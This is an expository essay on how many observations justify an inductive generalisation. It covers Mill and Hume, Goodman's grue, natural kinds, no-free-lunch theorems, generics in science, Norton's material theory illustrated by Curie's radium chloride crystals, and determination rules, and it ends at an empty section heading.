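# How many observations are enough: generalising from a few cases that are alike in only some respects

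## Why one case is sometimes enough and thousands are not

Inductive generalisation is the inference from some observed members of a class to the whole class. People had seen enough cases to know that salting preserves food, and that cats and dogs do not interbreed, long before anyone could explain either fact. How many cases are enough varies widely from one subject to another. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), treated this variation as the central puzzle of induction. He asked why a single instance is sometimes sufficient for a complete induction, while in other cases "myriads of concurring instances" with no known exception do very little to establish a universal claim.

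Mill's example of a single instance being enough is a chemist who announces the properties of a newly discovered substance. Other chemists, if they trust his accuracy, at once expect every further sample to behave the same way. Some may want to repeat the experiment, but only because they suspect he botched it; nobody doubts that one sound experiment would settle the matter. For the opposite case, Mill uses crows. He thought that even if every crow examined since the beginning of the world had been black, one unimpeachable witness who had caught and examined a grey crow in some unexplored region would outweigh all those observations.

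He also compared two generalisations supported by nearly equal evidence. For three thousand years Europeans had seen only white swans, and they wrongly concluded that all swans are white. They had also seen only people whose heads sit above their shoulders, though the evidence here was slightly weaker because the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported people whose heads grew below their shoulders. Yet the discovery of black swans gave nobody a reason to look for such people. The number of cases therefore cannot be what makes the claim about heads safer than the claim about swans.

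David Hume had already approached the difficulty differently in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He remarked that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet no one expects them all to taste the same. Only a long run of uniform trials gives people confidence about a result of that sort. This puzzled him, because if reason alone drew the conclusion, it should draw it as well from one trial as from a hundred, since the other ninety-nine are just like the first.

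### Induction by enumeration

A *case* is one observed thing or event, together with the properties observed in it. The *projected property* is the property found in the observed cases and inferred to hold of others. The *target class* consists of the things, mostly unobserved, that the conclusion is about. For Mill's chemist, the case is one sample, the projected property might be its melting point, and the target class is every sample of that substance. He would not project the sample's weight or the colour of its jar, though he may have observed both just as carefully.

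*Induction by enumeration* is the simplest way to generalise from cases to a target class: some As are B, so all As are B. Logicians have tended to look down on it. In *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2002) thinks this mistrust is undeserved, because so much of science relies on it alone. In his example, physicists cannot explain why the electron has the charge it has, but they believe that all electrons have the same charge because every reliable measurement has given the same result.

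Logicians once called checking every member of a class "perfect induction". W. S. Jevons, a nineteenth-century English logician, gave the example of the planets. Mercury, Venus, the Earth and the rest all move round the sun from west to east, and these are all the known planets, so all the known planets move that way. The conclusion is certain, but only because it covers nothing beyond the cases examined. Mill refused to call this induction because he thought an induction had to pass from known facts to unknown ones. The question of how many cases are enough arises only when some of the class remains unexamined.

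*The Problem of Induction*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the rule of enumeration with the condition that the evidence be "enough and variable". The condition is sensible, but it contains the whole difficulty. Norton argues that no refinement of the rule has removed this difficulty. In all the refinements he surveys, from Mill's methods for finding causes to versions in modern formal logic, two inductions can look essentially similar in form but differ greatly in strength. People often have firm intuitions about which is stronger, but those intuitions do not come from the rule.

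In arithmetic, where cases are easy to collect, generalising from many cases without an exception can lead to a true conclusion or a false one. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Norton counts it among the things people knew "pretty surely" by enumeration, long before anyone had a proof. The formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43 and 47 for n = 0, 1 and 2, and it continues to give primes up to n = 39. At n = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who stopped at n = 39 would have had forty cases and no exceptions, and would have been wrong to conclude that the formula always gives a prime.

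Anyone who examined the formula could have predicted that it would fail at n = 41, because each of its three terms is then divisible by 41, so the sum cannot be prime. No number of successful cases would have revealed this.

### Hume's problem

Inductions differ in strength, but however many cases one rests on, its premises can all be true and its conclusion false. Hume argued that anyone can conceive, without contradiction, that the course of nature changes. For example, something might fall from the clouds and resemble snow in every other respect, yet taste of salt or feel like fire. So we cannot prove by logic alone that the unobserved resembles the observed. We cannot prove it from experience either, because every argument from experience already assumes it, and using one here would be "going in a circle".

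Philosophers now call this Hume's problem, or the problem of induction. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, almost nobody before the twentieth century read Hume as posing a sceptical problem about induction, and Hume himself laid down rules for judging causes and effects.

If a finite set of cases entails nothing about the rest, then any answer to "how many are enough?" depends on an assumption about how alike the members of the target class are in the property being generalised. The cases alone cannot supply that assumption. A chemist who stops at one sample assumes that samples of a pure substance do not differ in melting point, while a naturalist who is unsatisfied with a thousand crows assumes that crows might well differ in colour.

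Generalising about one part of nature does not require assuming that all of nature is uniform. Mill noted that an induction about magnets would stand even if wind and weather were "the sport of chance", provided that magnets themselves behave regularly.

### Five eggs or 345

Probability makes the dependence exact. The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is the probability someone gives it before considering some evidence, and the *posterior probability* is the probability they give it afterwards. To calculate the posteriors, we multiply the prior of each rival hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. We then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the posteriors add up to one.

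A buyer wants to know whether all the eggs in a warehouse are fresh. There are a very large number of them, and before opening any, she thinks that either all of them are fresh or half are, and gives each possibility a prior of 1/2. She opens one egg, picked at random, and it is fresh. The probability of this result was 1 if all the eggs are fresh and 1/2 if half are. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 1/2 and 1/4, so the posterior probability that all the eggs are fresh is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. After five fresh eggs in a row, it is 32/33, or about 97%.

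If the buyer's only alternative to "all fresh" is instead "99 in every 100 fresh", and nothing else changes, finding five fresh eggs raises her confidence that all are fresh only from 50% to 51%. She would expect five fresh eggs on either hypothesis. To reach the 97% that five eggs gave her before, she would have to open 345 without finding a bad one. But if she knows that all the eggs were laid on the same day and have aged together, so that either all are fresh or all are stale, one fresh egg raises her confidence to 100%.

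A single formula covers all of this. With equal priors, the posterior probability of "all fresh" after n fresh eggs is

1 / (1 + qⁿ),

where q is the share of fresh eggs under the rival hypothesis: 0.5, 0.99 or 0 in the three versions. The buyer who knows that the eggs have aged together reasons as Mill's chemist does. The one who suspects a single bad egg in a hundred is in much the position of the naturalist among the crows. The prior matters as well, though in this example less dramatically. A buyer who starts out giving "all fresh" only 1 chance in 100, against "half fresh", needs twelve eggs where five did before.

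The arithmetic also partly answers Hume, who described the hundred instances as no different from the single one. Each is indeed no different when taken singly. But a run of a hundred fresh eggs would be extremely improbable if half the warehouse were stale, whereas one fresh egg would not, so the run can distinguish between hypotheses that a single egg leaves plausible.

That answer depends on the list of rival hypotheses, the priors, and the buyer having picked her eggs at random from the whole warehouse. Hume would rightly ask what justifies each of these. If she took every egg from the front shelf, she might learn very little about the eggs at the back, even after opening 345. Europeans had the same problem with swans, and seeing thousands more on the same rivers would not have helped them.

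### Where the assumption comes from

Mill answered his own question a chapter after he posed it. He wrote that a black swan was easier to believe in than a man with his head beneath his shoulders, before anyone had seen either, because experience had taught us that animals are less constant in their colours than in the general structure of their anatomy. A given number of cases supports a generalisation more strongly when generalisations of that sort have held up well before. If Mill is right, the chemist's confidence in a single sample rests on all the other substances whose samples chemists have found to be alike.

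Hume had made a similar point in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed that one experiment can teach us a cause if the experimenter makes it "with judgement" and removes irrelevant circumstances. He explained this by the "millions" of experiments that support a wider principle, that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects. The encyclopedia corrects him by pointing out that nobody can remove a circumstance within a single experiment. The experimenter has to repeat it without that circumstance, and then without another, so the decisive experiment is usually the last of a series. Either way, one case is enough because of many others, most of which are not cases of the generalisation in question.

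By Hume's standard, all of this is circular because it uses some inductions to justify others. Mill did not think the circle vicious. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive science*, he held that ordinary generalisations accumulate and interweave until they justify a second-order conclusion that all phenomena are subject to uniformity. This argument does not answer a sceptic who doubts every induction, because it starts from inductions.

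Someone who already trusts some inductions can judge which of two deserves more trust by stating the likeness each one assumes and then testing that assumption. For example, they can investigate whether colour varies more than body plan among animals. They can do this without first refuting the sceptic about induction. More recently, Norton (2025) argued along similar lines in *The Material Theory of Induction* that background facts warrant each induction and that an empiricist will look to experience to support those facts.

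A more awkward difficulty for Mill is the phrase "of that sort". The colour of swans is an instance of animal colour, which varies a good deal. It is also an instance of the colour of one kind of bird in one part of the world, which may hardly vary at all. How much assurance his rule gives depends on which description we choose, and the rule provides no way to choose. Mill half conceded this. He held that anything true of one case must also hold for every other case that fits some description, and added that "the only difficulty is, to find what description".

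So when we judge what a few cases support, we need to settle two questions before asking how many cases are enough. The first is which property is being claimed of which class. The second is which of the properties the cases share are relevant to the claimed one, as a sample's chemical purity is relevant to its melting point and its jar is not. The number of cases needed may then be one, five or 345, depending on how uniform the class is likely to be. Which cases to examine is a separate question, and Mill's test for it is demanding: if there were exceptions, would we have come across them by now? Finally, we need to ask how far the result extends, for example to an impure sample or to a river where nobody has yet looked at the swans.

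## Stating which property is generalised, and to which class

The ptarmigan is a grouse of northern mountains. A walker who meets a dozen of them in January will find every one white, and may conclude that ptarmigan are white all year round. The same dozen birds fit just as well with the claim that ptarmigan are white in winter and brown in summer. These claims disagree about every ptarmigan alive in July, and no number of further sightings in January will decide between them. (The seasonal claim is the true one.)

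The observations also leave open which class to generalise to. The walker's twelve birds are all ptarmigan, but they are also all grouse, and all birds on one mountain. The same twelve cases support "All grouse are white", which is false because the red grouse on the moors below is brown.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that any set of cases has this trouble. He used an invented property, *grue*. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue.

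Every emerald examined so far is green. They were all examined before 2030, so they are also all grue. Enumerating the same stones therefore leads to two conclusions, that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. Suppose a miner digs up a new emerald in 2031. It will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. No emerald has to change colour, because on the grue hypothesis the stones still in the ground in 2030 have always been blue.

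Examining more emeralds before 2030 does not help us decide between green and grue. If all emeralds are grue, every emerald examined before 2030 is green, so q in the egg buyer's formula, 1 / (1 + qⁿ), is 1. Someone who starts with equal confidence in the two hypotheses still has confidence 1/2 in each after a million emeralds. Waiting until 2030 would test this version of grue, but not the version with 2031 in its definition. If we are sure that emeralds are green, we already favoured green before examining any.

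Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as a trick just because its definition mentions a date, which is most people's first objection. A thing is *bleen* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so to them our word would be the one with a date in it. A ban on dates and seasons would also rule out the correct claim about ptarmigan.

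Goodman called a property *projectible* if its observed instances support the claim that further cases have it. In his examples, one piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that other pieces do, but one man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that the other men there are. Both inferences have the same form and start from one case.

### Entrenchment

Goodman himself explained the difference by how people have used the two words. They have often projected green from observed things to unobserved ones, but hardly ever grue. He called a term that has often been projected *entrenched*. When two hypotheses conflict and both fit all the evidence, his rule is to reject the one whose term is less entrenched. A newly coined term can still inherit entrenchment from a broader one, which Goodman illustrated with bags of marbles.

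The obvious objection is that entrenchment is a fact about which words people happened to use, and it is unclear why the colour of emeralds nobody has seen should depend on that. Goodman did not think he had to explain this. He held that we justify rules of inference by bringing them into agreement with the inferences we accept, and that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed".

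Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, replied that people accept some very bad rules. One is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number becomes more likely the longer it has failed to come up. Its reflective defenders have included Henry Coppée, a philosophy professor who taught in his 1874 logic textbook that the chances of a missing face of a die grow "stronger and stronger". Another is to judge a treatment by how many treated patients recover. Shown figures such as 581 cures and 83 failures with a treatment, against 287 cures and 41 failures without it, many people conclude that the treatment works, even though the cure rate is 87.5% in both groups.

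A defender of Goodman can reply, as Stich and Nisbett expected, that only rules that survive teaching and further reflection count. This handles the gambler, who can usually see that his rule conflicts with his other beliefs about dice, but it does not solve the problem of grue. A community that had always projected grue could have rules and inferences in perfect agreement, and by Goodman's standard its members ought to expect blue emeralds in 2030.

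### Natural kinds

In *Natural Kinds*, W. V. Quine (1969) used similarity to distinguish projectible properties from others. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the latter two are both grue. He held that projectible properties mark out *kinds*, groups of similar things, and that people are born with a sense of similarity. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he attributes this sense to natural selection, in so far as it helps us predict. He adds that science gradually replaces it with its own standards, which is why we now class whales with mammals rather than fish.

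Quine also used kinds to deal with the philosopher Carl Hempel's puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is a non-black non-raven, so it ought to support the claim about ravens, which seems absurd. Quine answered that "non-black" and "non-raven" are not projectible, because things that are not ravens, such as leaves and teapots, do not form a kind.

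Kinds would also explain why so few cases are sometimes enough. *Millikan's Historical Kinds* quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1948 that after hearing half a dozen seals bark, you confidently say that seals bark "because you are persuaded in advance that either all seals bark or none do". He regarded the doctrine of natural kinds as a useful but provisional stage on the way to more fundamental laws.

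All natural selection so far took place before 2030, so animals that expected the world to be grue would have found exactly as much food as animals that expected it to be green. Trusting our sense of similarity after 2030 because it evolved is therefore another induction. This did not worry Quine, who thought philosophers may use the results of science like anyone else, but it means that his appeal to evolution does not answer Hume.

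A more practical objection is that similarity depends on what we want to know. Goodman preferred to speak of "relevant" kinds, which people devise for particular purposes, and he did not think nature supplied a single correct list. A jeweller and a chemist may well sort the same stones differently, and both may be right. Hacking (2007) describes the present state of the theory of natural kinds as a "scholastic twilight".

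### Why counting shared properties does not work

Counting how many properties cases share does not remove the need to state the property and the class, because the count cannot separate similar cases from those "alike in only some respects". The physicist Satosi Watanabe published a proof of this in 1969. It is known as the ugly duckling theorem because, by such a count, a duckling is exactly as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

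Take three birds. One swan is white and has a ring on its leg, another swan is white and has no ring, and the duckling is grey and has no ring. Treat two descriptions as the same property if they are true of the same birds. A property then amounts to a yes or a no for each bird, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them:

| Property | Ringed swan | Unringed swan | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| white and grey | no | no | no |
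| ringed | yes | no | no |
| white and unringed | no | yes | no |
| grey | no | no | yes |
| white | yes | yes | no |
| ringed or grey | yes | no | yes |
| unringed | no | yes | yes |
| ringed or unringed | yes | yes | yes |

The two swans share two properties, "white" and "ringed or unringed". The ringed swan and the duckling also share two, "ringed or grey" and "ringed or unringed". The unringed swan and the duckling share two as well. Any two things also share equally many properties in a larger collection. With n distinguishable things there are 2ⁿ properties. A property that two particular things share is true of both and can be true or false of each of the other n − 2, so any two things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

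The two swans still do not group together if we reject "ringed or grey" as not a real property and count only simple ones like colour and rings. The unringed swan matches the other swan in colour and the duckling in having no ring, so it is equally similar to both.

The choice of simple properties raises the problem of grue again. We can call a bird *matched* if it is either white and ringed or grey and unringed. Someone who takes "white" and "matched" as the simple properties can then define "ringed" as "white and matched, or grey and unmatched". They would say the ringed swan and the duckling have one property in common, since both are matched, while we would say they have none.

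The statement "these cases are alike in few properties" has no definite meaning until someone decides how much each property counts. A mineralogist gives great weight to a crystal's form and none to the drawer it came from. Whether two specimens count as similar depends on this weighting, which has to come from knowledge of minerals.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The same difficulty arises for methods of prediction. Suppose there are three rivers, and on each of them the swans are either all white or all black. There are eight possibilities, each of which is a Boolean function that assigns one of two colours to each river. A naturalist visits rivers 1 and 2 and has to predict the colour of the swans on river 3. The "same" method predicts the colour she found on river 2, and the "opposite" method predicts the other colour.

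| River 1 | River 2 | River 3 | "Same" method | "Opposite" method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | white | white | right | wrong |
| white | white | black | wrong | right |
| white | black | white | wrong | right |
| white | black | black | right | wrong |
| black | white | white | right | wrong |
| black | white | black | wrong | right |
| black | black | white | wrong | right |
| black | black | black | right | wrong |

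Each method is right in four of the eight cases, and so is every other method, because for any pair of results on rivers 1 and 2 there is one function with white swans on river 3 and one with black. The same is true with more rivers, since a naturalist who has visited 999 out of 1,000 is still left with two functions, which disagree about the last river. In 1996 David Wolpert proved general results of this kind, now called *no-free-lunch theorems*. If we average over all possible functions with equal weight, every learning method does equally well on the inputs it has not seen.

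The usual reply is that the functions are not all equally likely. Weighting them equally is an extreme opinion about swans, even though it sounds open-minded. With 20 rivers, only two of the 1,048,576 functions make all the swans the same colour, so the naturalist who uses equal weights is almost certain from the start that colour varies from river to river without any pattern.

A modest change to the weights makes learning possible. Suppose she gives each of the two uniform functions on three rivers a weight of 1/4 and each of the other six a weight of 1/12. After she sees white swans on two rivers, the two functions that fit her observations have weights of 1/4 and 1/12, so the probability of white swans on the third is 3/4.

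Recent versions of this reply are more precise. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald point out that the theorems treat a learning method as working from data alone. Many standard methods also take a model as input, and through it the user states what sort of pattern to expect. One can then show that the method is good relative to that model.

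Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2023 that data from real problems tend to be far simpler than data from a function picked at random, meaning that a short computer program could reproduce them. They found that neural networks also favour simple patterns, which would explain why the same few designs work on so many problems. Their evidence comes from data already collected, so their argument is circular in the way Hume described, as Mill's was. But it still gives someone with a few cases and a practical question a good reason not to worry about an average over all functions.

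### One case in many classes

Choosing the class is difficult when a case belongs to several classes that support different conclusions. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether he should go.

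The two statistics do not show whether people who belong to both groups benefit or come to harm. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 Englishmen came to harm, that 900 of 1,000 people with consumption got better, and that 50 people belong to both groups. All 50 might have got better, if 900 of the other 950 Englishmen came to harm and 850 of the other 950 consumptives got better. All 50 might equally have come to harm, if 850 of the other Englishmen came to harm and 900 of the other consumptives got better. The only way to find out what happened to the 50 is to look at their own results.

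Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every case belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the frequency of a property can differ between them. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but narrower classes contain fewer cases. Englishmen of Smith's age with consumption match him better than Englishmen in general, but there may be only three on record, and the narrowest class contains only Smith. Narrowing the class also doesn't help when the added restriction is irrelevant to the property, such as including only people called John.

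### How much to claim

After choosing a property and a class, one still has to decide how much to claim. A few black ravens might support the prediction that the next raven will be black, the claim that most ravens are black, or the claim that all are. People would most naturally say "ravens are black", which is weaker than "all ravens are black" because an albino raven does not refute it.

The same cases can support these conclusions to very different degrees. After five fresh eggs, the buyer who suspected one bad egg in a hundred was only 51% confident that all were fresh, but she could be 99.5% sure that the next one would be. That is enough if she only wants to make an omelette. Before she opened any, she was already certain that most were fresh.

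Sentences like "ravens are black", known as *generics*, attribute a property to a kind without indicating how many members have it. Adding "most" gives a poor paraphrase. "Ducks lay eggs" is acceptable even though most ducks do not, since males and ducklings don't, and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is acceptable even though very few do. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false, even though most books are paperbacks.

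Schiller, in *Genericity and Inductive Inference*, argues that the generalisations that observed instances support are generics. The argument starts from the premise that evidence makes an action rational by supporting a belief behind it. Suppose you are camping and learn that two mosquitoes in the park have passed on West Nile. You know that well under 1% of the mosquitoes there are likely to carry it. You cannot conclude that all of them do, or even most, but it is reasonable to avoid the next mosquito. According to Schiller, you are acting on the generic belief that mosquitoes in this park carry West Nile.

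Schiller points out that we can always save a universal claim by shrinking the class. Someone who has seen several koalas with sharp teeth at a zoo can safely believe that all the koalas they saw there have sharp teeth, but this gives up what we wanted, a belief about koalas in general. On Schiller's account, universal conclusions are sometimes reasonable, but only with extra knowledge, as when someone has seen 35 striped South China tigers and knows that there are at most about 40 in the wild.

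The mosquito example is less convincing than it looks. Insect repellent is cheap and West Nile can be serious, so even a small probability of infection justifies using it, and a camper who thinks in probabilities doesn't need the generic. Schiller accepts that probabilities determine what it is rational to do, and presents generic belief as an easier approximation for people who cannot do the calculations. That seems right as psychology, but a camper cannot use a belief with no quantity in it to decide whether to put on repellent or go home.

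Schiller also borrows a case in which a law makes every emerald either green or blue at random, and by luck all of them are green. Schiller thinks that someone who has seen 100 green emeralds may reasonably treat emeralds as green things. Someone who knows that the colours are random has no reason to do this, however many green emeralds they have seen.

### How widely scientists state their conclusions

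Scientists often use generics. *Generalization Bias in Science* (Peters, Krauss and Braganza, 2022) reviews several studies of how researchers describe the class their results apply to. Rad, Martingano and Ginges examined 223 articles published in *Psychological Science* between 2014 and 2017. About 94% of the 447 studies in them sampled only people in Western countries, but 76% drew conclusions that were not limited to people in those countries.

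DeJesus and colleagues examined the titles, abstracts and lists of highlights of 1,149 psychology articles from 11 journals. They found at least one generic (a statement of the form "people do such-and-such") in 89% of the articles. Most of the articles did not mention the demographics of the sample. Studies with larger samples were not more likely to use generics, which suggests that authors do not reserve them for their better-supported results.

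Researchers can also state too wide a class when they study words or animals rather than people. Peters and colleagues describe language experiments in which researchers tested a particular set of words or sentences and drew conclusions about language in general. Psychologists have likewise written about "the chimpanzee" after studying chimpanzees that grew up in barren institutions.

An author might object that they never meant "people do such-and-such" to include everyone, since generics allow exceptions and other scientists will assume "other things being equal". Peters and colleagues reply that many psychologists have complained about generics, which they would not have done if readers understood them this way. But the complaints show only that some readers take generics more broadly.

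Better evidence comes from an experiment by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman with imaginary animals called lorches. When they told people that 30% of lorches had some feature, people tended to accept that "lorches have" it. When they stated the generic and asked what percentage of lorches had the feature, the average answer was over 90%. The participants were all Westerners and lorches do not exist, so the exact figures may not carry over to readers of journals. But if those readers respond in a similar way, an author can write a generic based on a minority of cases and leave them believing it applies to nearly everyone. So even if Schiller is right that instances support generics, a generic is a bad way to report those instances.

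Peters and colleagues think that authors overgeneralise mostly without noticing, through an automatic tendency that pressure to publish makes worse. Their evidence that the tendency is automatic is indirect, since most of the experiments they cite tested non-scientists. But DeJesus and colleagues did report finding unintended generics in their own published papers.

Nobody could state the class with complete accuracy, as Peters and colleagues also show. If three yes-or-no traits might affect a result, they divide people into eight groups, and the result could hold in any of 2⁸ = 256 combinations of those groups. If any difference between individuals might matter, a population of only 100 people has more than 10³⁰ possible combinations. An author can mention a few qualifications at most, and has to know which traits affect the result in order to choose them.

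## Finding out which shared properties matter

In her 1903 doctoral dissertation, Marie Curie reported in passing that radium chloride crystals had "exactly the same appearance" as those of barium chloride. She had obtained only a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride from several tons of uranium ore residue, and separating it from barium chloride had taken several thousand crystallisations. Ten years later the physicist Ernest Rutherford stated, as a general fact, that radium salts crystallise in the same form as the matching barium salts. Hardly anyone had seen a crystal of radium chloride, but Norton, who uses the episode as his main example, found that scientists accepted the claim into the literature without hesitation.

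### Why the crystal system could be generalised

Curie's specks shared many properties that she did not expect other samples to have. They were all in Paris, she had prepared them all, and each weighed less than half a gram. She could not have generalised about their exact shape either, because crystals of one substance come in many shapes. Common salt usually forms cubes, but it can form octahedra if it crystallises with urea present. A chemist who found one perfect cube of salt would therefore not conclude that every salt crystal is a perfect cube.

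The crystals of a substance usually share a *crystal system*. Crystallographers sort crystals into seven systems by the lengths of their axes and the angles between them. In the cubic system, the three axes are equal and meet at right angles. This is true of both the cube and the octahedron, so both forms of salt belong to this system. Barium chloride belongs to the monoclinic system, in which the axes are unequal and two of them meet at a slant.

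The French mineralogist René Just Haüy explained around 1800 why the system stays the same when the shape varies. He thought that every crystal of a substance consists of tiny blocks of one shape. The blocks can pile up in different ways, which changes the outline of the crystal but not the blocks. A slanting face is a staircase of blocks with steps too small to see.

Haüy's principle that each substance has only one crystal form holds generally, but not always. Carbon crystallises both as graphite and as diamond, and titanium oxide forms three different minerals. Chemists call this *polymorphism*. If the principle had no exceptions, one sample with form B would prove that all samples of the substance have form B. Because of polymorphism, anyone who reasons from one sample takes the risk that the substance has a second form.

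Curie reduced this risk by saying only that radium chloride and barium chloride crystallise alike. Radium and barium are so similar chemically that if radium chloride had a second crystal form, barium chloride would probably have one too, so her claim could still be true if the salts proved polymorphic.

Some apparent exceptions arise because two substances have been mistaken for one. Haüy was troubled by a mineral called heavy spar, because the angles at which it split differed by three and a half degrees between samples from Sicily and Derbyshire. Later work showed that the Sicilian mineral was barium sulphate and the Derbyshire one strontium sulphate, so the difference was not an exception to the principle that samples of the same mineral split at the same angles.

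### Norton's material theory

Norton's *material theory of induction* holds that facts about the subject, not universal rules, make an inductive inference good or bad. Norton defends this in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* by arguing that an inductive conclusion always goes beyond its premises, so any rule of induction would fail in some circumstances. For example, "Past winters were snowy, so future winters will be snowy" is a good inference where the climate is stable and a bad one where it is warming. The form of the argument is the same in both places, so we can only tell whether the inference is good by studying the climate.

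On this theory, an inference can be good even if the person making it does not know the fact that supports it. Norton therefore separates whether an inference is good from how we can tell. Someone with only a few cases needs to answer the second question. The theory gives them no formula for this, but they can use it to decide what to investigate. A chemist who worries about polymorphism could crystallise the salt under different conditions, which would be a better test for it than repeating the first experiment.

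One objection is that these facts must themselves be established by induction. Nobody has examined every crystalline substance, so even the weakened version of Haüy's principle is a generalisation from cases. Norton accepts this, but replies that chemists support such facts by ordinary research, which relies on further facts, and he sees no special difficulty at any particular step. Like Mill's similar answer, this will not satisfy Hume's sceptic, but it explains that Curie needed so few crystals because chemists had already spent a century studying other substances.

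### Whether a prior could do the same work

A Bayesian might object that we don't need a separate theory, because a prior probability can represent facts about crystals. Suppose a chemist thinks a new salt has a 95% chance of having only one crystal system, and considers each of the seven equally likely. Before she sees a sample, her probability that the salt always crystallises in the cubic system is 0.95/7, or about 14%. One cubic sample raises this to 95%. The sample rules out the other six as the salt's only system, but leaves the chance that it has more than one at 5%.

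If every polymorphous salt has two equally common forms in different crystal systems, a second cubic sample raises the probability that all samples of the salt are cubic only from 95% to 97%. The 95% is an invented figure, but the calculation matches what chemists do. They learn nearly everything about a salt's crystal system from the first sample, and the remaining doubt comes from polymorphism.

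One of Norton's three replies concerns where the priors come from. If the chemist treats the samples as independent, she is like the naturalist who gave equal weight to every pattern of swan colours. She starts almost certain that the samples will not all be cubic, and no number of cubic samples would change what she expects of the next. If she instead lets each cubic sample make her more confident that the next will be cubic, Norton thinks she becomes too credulous, because the same reasoning would support "all samples of radium chloride are in Paris".

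The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. A Bayesian can give the claim about Paris a tiny prior and the claim about crystal systems a large one. Norton would say she can do this only because she already knows some chemistry. That seems right, but it does not show that her prior is a bad way to record what she knows.

He also objects that Curie had no such numbers. A Bayesian could try to get them by counting how many known salts have more than one form, but would have to decide whether to count all salts, all chlorides, or only the salts of metals similar to radium, which is the reference class problem again.

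Norton regards his remaining reply as the most serious. The calculation started with the hypothesis that the salt belongs to a crystal *system*, a description that took crystallographers generations to find. A coarser description would have given a trivial result, such as that radium chloride forms crystals. A finer one, such as the exact shape, would have differed from sample to sample, so no single hypothesis would have fitted them all. The Bayesian formula is useful only once the chemist has the right description, and by then almost any method of induction will give the right answer.

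### Natural kinds

In *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground*, Kornblith (1993) gives a more general reason why some small samples are enough. He defines a natural kind as a stable cluster of properties that are bound together in nature. Gold's density, melting point and resistance to rust, for example, go together because they all depend on the structure of its atoms, so a chemist can learn all three from one pure sample.

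Kornblith also argues that human concepts presuppose natural kinds, and that our habits of inference tend to give us true beliefs wherever such kinds exist. In 1971, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman criticised people's habit of confidently judging whole populations from extremely small samples. If Kornblith is right, this habit may serve us well with minerals and animal species, even though it misleads us about voters.

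Norton doubts that we can use natural kinds to identify good inductions. Salt is clearly a natural kind and a perfect cube is a natural shape, yet "all salt crystals are perfect cubes" is false. If we define natural kinds as those that support induction, using them to identify good inductions is circular.

Kornblith's definition avoids this circle because it is based on causes. But knowing that salt is a kind does not tell us which of a sample's properties belong to the cluster. For that, we need to know which properties occur together.

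### Determination rules

Bartha, in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees with Norton that no universal schema can tell good analogies from bad ones. But he thinks facts alone are enough for only a restricted class of analogies, and that partly formal criteria are useful too. One such criterion describes the form a helpful background fact takes, whatever its subject.

Todd Davies and Stuart Russell's *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987) gives an example in which Bob and John each own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too. But if John's car is red, we learn nothing about the colour of Bob's. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, so their similarity cannot explain why only the first inference is good.

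The difference is that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year fix its price but not its colour. A *determination* is a regularity of this sort, by which cases that agree in one set of properties also agree in another. For two yes-or-no properties, "P determines Q" means

∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) or ∀x (P(x) → ¬Q(x)).

In words, either everything that is P is also Q, or nothing that is P is Q. For properties with more than two values, such as price, "F determines G" means that for all x and y,

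if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

A class is *homogeneous* in a property if all its members have the same value of that property. So F determines G when every class whose members have the same value of F is homogeneous in G.

The rule about cars does not contain any prices, so Bob can know it without knowing what his car is worth. He also needs the price of John's car, and with both he can deduce the price of his own. Davies and Russell insisted that the background knowledge should not give the answer by itself, because the observed case would then be redundant.

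If one property determines another, one case for each value of the first is enough. Davies and Russell imagine a database of 7,500 car models. If model determined price, one price per model would complete the database, and a second price for any model would add no information.

Similarity in other respects adds nothing either. In another of their examples, we want to know Jack's native language. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is also male and six feet tall, but he is Italian and speaks Italian. Jill is British, female and two inches shorter, and she speaks English. Jack has more in common with Giuseppe, but if nationality determines native language, only Jill's case is evidence about Jack's, and it is enough to conclude that his native language is English.

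*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* (2021) points out that on this account the reasoning becomes purely deductive. The uncertainty is still there, but it is now in the rule. "Nationality determines native language" has exceptions, and Davies and Russell's own version excludes the Swiss. The inference to Jack's language is exactly as safe as the rule, just as a chemist's inference from one sample is as safe as Haüy's principle.

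### How to establish a determination

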